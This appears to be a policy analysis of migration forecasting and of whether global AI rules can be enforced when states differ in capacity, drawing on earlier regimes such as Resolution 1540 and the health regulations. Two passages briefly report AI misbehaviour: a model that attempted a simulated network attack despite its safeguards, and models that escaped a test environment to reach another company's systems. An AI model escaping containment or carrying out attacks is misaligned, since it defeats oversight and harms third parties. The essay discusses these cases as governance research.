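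### How forecasts go wrong

Forecasts of mass migration often start from the number of people who would like to move, which is much larger than the number who do. Benček and Schneiderheinze's working paper cites a Gallup estimate that 750 million people would like to move. About 272 million people lived outside their country of birth or nationality in 2019, and Bergh and colleagues report that roughly 0.6% of the world's population migrates every five years. At that rate, moving 750 million people would take about 80 years.

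Another mistake is to count residence permits as arrivals. Clemens's 2020 paper describes official data in which migration from Mexico to the United States rose by 55% between 1995 and 2010. Many of the permits went to people who had arrived years before, and actual migration had fallen by about half.

Displacement forecasts have a different weakness, because the number of displaced people changes so slowly that even a forecast of no change has a small error. Such a forecast made in December 2025 would have been off by only 0.3% six months later, and in 2025 it would have missed by less than 5%. A machine-learning model with an average error of 5% may therefore be no more accurate than assuming no change.

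The number of people who newly flee abroad is much harder to predict. It was almost 5.4 million in 2025 and 1.4 million in the first half of 2026, though half-year figures are provisional and may rise. A forecast based on the 2025 pace would have been 2.7 million for that half-year, almost double the provisional figure. Simple averages also miss sudden crises such as the one in Lebanon, where fighting displaced nearly 1.1 million people in the first half of 2026 and 732,600 had returned after a ceasefire in April.

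A useful test of a forecasting tool is therefore whether it predicts new displacement in each country better than last year's figure does, especially in countries that were calm when the forecast was made. Aid agencies also need to know how far ahead the warning comes. A model that raises its estimate after shelling starts is useful for counting displaced people, but it doesn't give agencies time to move food or tents in advance.

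### Flows to track separately

A single migration total can't test whether falling behind is pushing people out, because several of its parts would move in opposite directions.

| Flow | Likely effect of falling behind | What to count | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight within a country | Rises if the government loses territory | New displacements each half-year | Taking a lower total for peace |
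| Flight to neighbouring countries | Rises with violence or collapse | People by date of arrival | Counting new registrations as new arrivals |
| Work migration to rich countries | Uncertain for some years, then probably lower | Change in the number of residents born in each country | Using surveys of wishes, or permits |
| Emigration of skilled staff | Rises as governance worsens | Funded posts that stay vacant | Assuming that each departure ends a service |
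| Returns | No clear direction | Returnees still at home a year later | Treating every return as voluntary and safe |

The clearest evidence that a wider gap is driving migration would be more people fleeing to neighbouring countries from states that are falling behind, while work migration from the same states to rich countries stays flat or falls. If work migration to rich countries rose steadily over a decade or more as incomes there grew, the more likely explanation would be that those states were catching up.

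## Judging which global AI rules remain feasible

AI can do harm across borders, so governments are discussing common rules for it. A state that can't run its own payroll may be unable to enforce them. This matters most for rules that fail if a single weak state doesn't enforce them, and less for rules that work as long as a few strong states do.

### The strongest, the total and the weakest

The distinction comes from the study of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) analysed two other cases. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution alone determines the amount, and under the weakest-link rule, the smallest does.

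The economist Scott Barrett applied the three cases to states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). American researchers developed the polio vaccines for Americans, and other countries then used them, so one strong contributor was enough. Limiting climate change depends on total greenhouse gas emissions, because a given cut has the same effect whichever country makes it. Wiping out a disease depends on the weakest country, since the disease can spread again from anywhere it survives.

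Suppose five states have capacities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and AI then adds 0.1 to some of them.

| | Strongest | Total | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| AI helps the top three | 1.0 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| AI helps the bottom two | 0.9 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

AI that helps only strong states improves the first two scores and leaves the third unchanged. The same gain in the two weakest states would double the third score.

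Writers disagree about which case is harder. According to an article on Oxford University Press's blog (2015), best-shot problems are generally easier because one powerful state or a small coalition can solve them. Hirshleifer's model suggests the opposite. If only the best effort counts, everyone is tempted to wait for somebody else, whereas in a chain each member knows that its own failure ruins the result. The two views are compatible when states differ in capacity. Hirshleifer's reasoning explains why states would want to do their part in a chain, but a state that lacks the capacity to do so still breaks it.

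### Sorting AI rules by who has to act

A limit on training frontier models is a weakest-link rule, because it works only if every state that could train one respects it. Few states besides the United States and China have the computing power to train one, so the limit needs only a few states' cooperation. Most fragile states would comply automatically.

A ban that every participating state must enforce is much easier to maintain with fewer states. If each state had a 99% chance of enforcing it and their failures were unrelated, ten states would all succeed about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). With 190 states, the chance would be about 15%.

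As training gets cheaper, more countries must enforce a limit on dangerous models for it to work. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and the computing power needed for the same performance keeps halving every eight months. After four years it would take about 1,600 chips, which companies in many countries could afford. A limit on any fixed level of ability therefore only delays its spread. A limit on only the newest and largest models could rely on a few countries for longer, but it would not cover older dangerous models.

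A rule about publishing open-weight models needs cooperation only from the few states whose companies can build strong ones, but a rule about using published models needs police and courts everywhere. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July 2026 and found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Each country that can arrest people who misuse such models reduces the harm somewhat, unless offenders can easily move to the country with the worst police.

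Incident reporting also depends mostly on the total. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A developer's home government can require such reports. A weak state would have fewer incidents to report, and it might not notice an attack on its own computers.

An unwilling strong state can damage a reporting system more than a weak state can. China concealed the outbreak of the lung disease SARS, which then spread around the world within weeks. China had no legal duty to report the outbreak, because international rules then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. An AI rule that lists only known kinds of incident would likewise leave states with no duty to report new kinds.

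Protecting citizens from harmful uses of AI fits none of the three cases well. If a government's software wrongly cuts off a widow's pension, she needs a court or an official in her own country, and a good appeals system in another country doesn't help her. A global agreement could raise the average standard without changing anything in the weakest states. Safeguards that developers build into their products are an exception, since they can reach users in every country where the product is available.

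### How weak members fared in earlier regimes

Three international regimes, meaning sets of rules with bodies to apply them, have tried to get every state to build some basic capacity.

The nearest parallel to a worldwide ban on AI misuse is Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in 2004. It requires every member to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state groups, control its exports and borders, and secure dangerous materials. The Stimson Center has called it a "sweeping, unfunded" mandate.

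By November 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had reported on what they were doing or planned to do, but only 39 had submitted a plan of action, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council* (2025). Forty-six states were offering help, but the committee received five new requests for it that year.

Asking for help takes some capacity, because an official has to know what the country's laws lack, write the request and follow up. Some governments may also care more about an insurgency than about export licences. In a Security Council debate in 2025, delegates including Sierra Leone's stressed the need for technical assistance, according to the United Nations. The committee had only just produced its first guide to national export controls, 21 years after the resolution. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, reports that preparations have begun for a full review in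 2027. These figures all count documents, so they are weak evidence of whether a border post would stop a shipment.

The International Health Regulations require 196 states to be able to detect, assess, report and respond to outbreaks, and the first deadline was June 2012. *Toward a Common Secure Future*, a review of four commissions that followed the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, reports that of 193 states, 64 said they had the required capacities, 81 asked for more time and 48 didn't answer. The states assessed themselves, so the number with working systems may have been lower than 64.

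Progress since then has been uneven. In the World Health Organization's Western Pacific region, states' average self-reported score rose from 68% in 2021 to 72% in 2022, then fell to 66% in 2023. *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities*, which analyses these scores, left out states with missing data, which may well be among the weakest. High scores also don't guarantee that a state will perform well in a crisis. According to *Advancing IHR capacities in the DRC*, rich countries generally report better scores, but COVID-19 exposed serious failures in their coordination and supply chains.

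Strong states can also opt out. The regulations bind every member that doesn't explicitly reject them, so they cover weak states without a long ratification process. When amendments took effect in September 2025, 11 states had rejected them and two had entered reservations, according to the Third World Network, a campaign group. The United States was one of the 11.

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, puts pressure on countries with weak controls by publishing a "grey list" of them. Banks then treat business in those countries as riskier. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being listed cut a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.

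In October 2025 the task force took Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa off the grey list after they carried out agreed reforms. The first three were on the World Bank's list of fragile states at the time, so fragile governments can meet a demanding standard when enough money depends on it. This doesn't show that they now catch more money launderers. The pressure also depends on a country having banking ties to lose. North Korea had few left, and it has spent more than a decade on the harsher "black list" with little sign of reform.

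### Help or penalties

Political scientists and lawyers have argued for decades about why states break international rules. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep their treaties. They held that breaches usually come from vague wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that big changes take, and that the best remedy is clearer rules and practical help. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance looks good mainly because most treaties require little that states wouldn't have done anyway. They argued that states have more to gain by cheating on treaties that require more of them, so those treaties need more enforcement.

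The 96% reporting rate under Resolution 1540 supports Downs and his colleagues' argument, because filing a report takes little effort. The health regulations fit the Chayeses' argument better, because few governments gain from being unable to detect an epidemic, and most governments that missed the deadline asked for more time.

Conroy (2017), in *Nonproliferation Regime Compliance*, tested what predicts whether states carry out Resolution 1540. Across all countries, a strong rule of law and good compliance among a country's neighbours were both associated with better implementation. But his case studies did not fit this pattern. Argentina and South Africa, where he expected low to medium scores, did well, and Malaysia, where he expected a high score, did badly. Conroy concluded that a country's region is a better guide than its rule of law, but this fits Argentina and South Africa somewhat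 poorly, since both also scored well above their regions. The Malaysian case at least suggests that a capable state may not give a rule much priority.

For AI, the debate depends on which states each rule would burden. A limit on training AI models would heavily restrict the United States and China but require nothing of Chad. If 150 states signed it, nearly all would comply from the first day, so the compliance rate would be almost meaningless. Downs and his colleagues would look only at the few states with something to give up. A duty to prosecute AI-assisted fraud would require a lot of Chad. In that case, the Chayeses' remedy of training and legal help makes more sense, provided the government wants to prosecute the fraud.

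The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, used both methods. From 1990 it paid developing countries for the extra cost of giving up the harmful chemicals, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. Barrett credits this combination with persuading countries to join. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?*, adds that the chemicals had cheap substitutes, while greenhouse gases did not. A weak state would give up little by agreeing not to host banned AI projects, so that part of an AI treaty resembles the Montreal Protocol, while the part that binds the leading developers looks more like climate policy.

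### Who takes part now

In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven leading AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from Britain's 2023 safety summit. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none.

The UN has since tried to include every country. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, and a 40-member scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI. The United States opposed the panel. Taking part also helps a government less if it lacks specialists. Heather Baser, in another chapter of the Task Force's volume, found that most developing countries lacked the capacity to negotiate agreements on global public goods or to carry them out.

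Larger powers offer other countries AI training and resources. China announced an AI capacity-building plan for developing countries in 2024, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The US government and a group of technology companies pledged more than $100 million in 2024 for access to models, computing credits and training, though the government now puts more emphasis on selling complete AI packages. Most of this would help countries use AI, but training people to use AI doesn't provide the investigators, prosecutors and people who can preserve digital evidence that a government needs to enforce a rule.

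Regional bodies may suit small states better, because one team of specialists could serve many of them. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations published a guide to AI governance the same year. Neither document is binding on member states. Conroy's finding that neighbours comply to similar degrees modestly supports working through regions, although the similarity may simply be due to their similar incomes and institutions.

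### Whether weak states become havens

Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, said in 2004 that the world's defences were only as strong as their weakest link. American strategy at the time also treated failing states as a greater threat than conquering ones. The same worry applies to AI, because developers or criminals could move activities banned elsewhere to a state that can't stop them.

Oppenheim (2014), in *When States Fall Apart*, used data on international terrorism and pandemics to test an older version of this worry, that failed states export such dangers. He found that they mostly do not. Broken security forces, poor services and ruined infrastructure often made them less likely to do so than states with more capacity.

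His result probably holds for training large models. A data centre needs steady power, fast connections and a reliable supply of chips, and its owners want some assurance that soldiers won't seize it. A developer trying to escape a training limit would do better in a rich or middle-income country with a friendly government. A state that is catching up therefore becomes a more useful haven than it was before if it gains power stations and data centres faster than it gains regulators.

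Misuse needs much less equipment. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British estimate that a full AI-run attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65 in early 2026. Someone with a laptop could rent the computing power abroad, and the local police would be needed only if another country asked them to make an arrest.

Online fraud shows how this can work. Criminal groups run large scam centres in parts of Myanmar that the central government does not control, an exception to Oppenheim's pattern. They brought in the infrastructure they needed from outside. Thailand cut off electricity and internet supplies to several of these border areas in February 2025, and in October the American company SpaceX disabled more than 2,500 of its satellite terminals near suspected centres. Outsiders who controlled the supplies could therefore act where the local state couldn't, much as European navies helped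 to beat back Somalia's pirates. But the scams continued, and AI companies can't cut off a criminal's access to an open-weight model that he has already downloaded.

### Whether a wider gap makes agreement easier

A wider gap reduces the number of states that have to agree on how companies build the most advanced AI. This helps because, as Barrett shows, a treaty holds if members can credibly threaten to punish cheating. Two countries can each answer the other's cheating by cheating too. In a large group, members who punish one defector by ending their own cooperation may hurt themselves more, so the threat is not credible.

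Needing fewer parties for an agreement on AI rules does not make those parties willing to agree. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who argued that those best placed to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, while those keenest to regulate it have the least leverage. A wider gap in governing capacity worsens this mismatch by giving still more leverage to the states that expect to gain most from AI. It also does not ease the rivalry between the United States and China.

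A wider gap makes it harder to agree on rules about how people use AI. States that get little from AI have little reason to spend scarce officials on policing it. Threatening to cut off their access is also a poor penalty if they have hardly any. The sanction on Nigeria worked because the country needed foreign banks.

Strong states could pay for the help themselves, and the smallpox campaign shows why that can be worthwhile. Eradication saved the United States about $150 million a year, according to figures Barrett cites, while all the foreign aid for the campaign came to about $98 million. The United States alone could have recovered that sum in about eight months. But voluntary contributions were small, and the campaign nearly failed. Donors have less reason to be generous with help for policing AI, because it would have to continue for years, whereas eradication let countries stop vaccinating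 for good.

Access to AI could be a cheaper reward. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop AI or buy access to it for a broad group of countries. Precedents include Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank. Unlike a vaccine maker, which has to produce every extra dose, an AI developer can let another ministry use an existing model for little more than the cost of running it. Governments that valued this access would risk losing it if they broke the rules.

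Britain's proposal for a Manchester Compact would test several of these arguments. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four "guardrails" for the compact, which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 G20 presidency.

| Guardrail | Who would have to act | How much weak states could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| People can tell when AI goes wrong and step in | Leading developers and their governments | Little |
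| Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | Mainly the same governments | Little for now, more as AI spreads |
| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | Governments with testing bodies | Little |
| AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Every state | A great deal |

The G20 suits the first three. It includes the United States and China but no low-income country, although the African Union has a seat. The obstacles there are political. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain plans to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law. Slow talks could therefore delay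 both.

The fourth guardrail depends on governments that won't take part in negotiating it. Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, but the stated purpose is the safety of frontier models, which hardly any weak state builds. A police force in Malawi would benefit more from help tracing fraud committed with a model already on the internet. The fourth guardrail will have a better chance than the precedents suggest if the final text includes money for that kind of work and poorer governments apply for it in larger numbers than the five that asked for help under Resolution 1540 in 2025.
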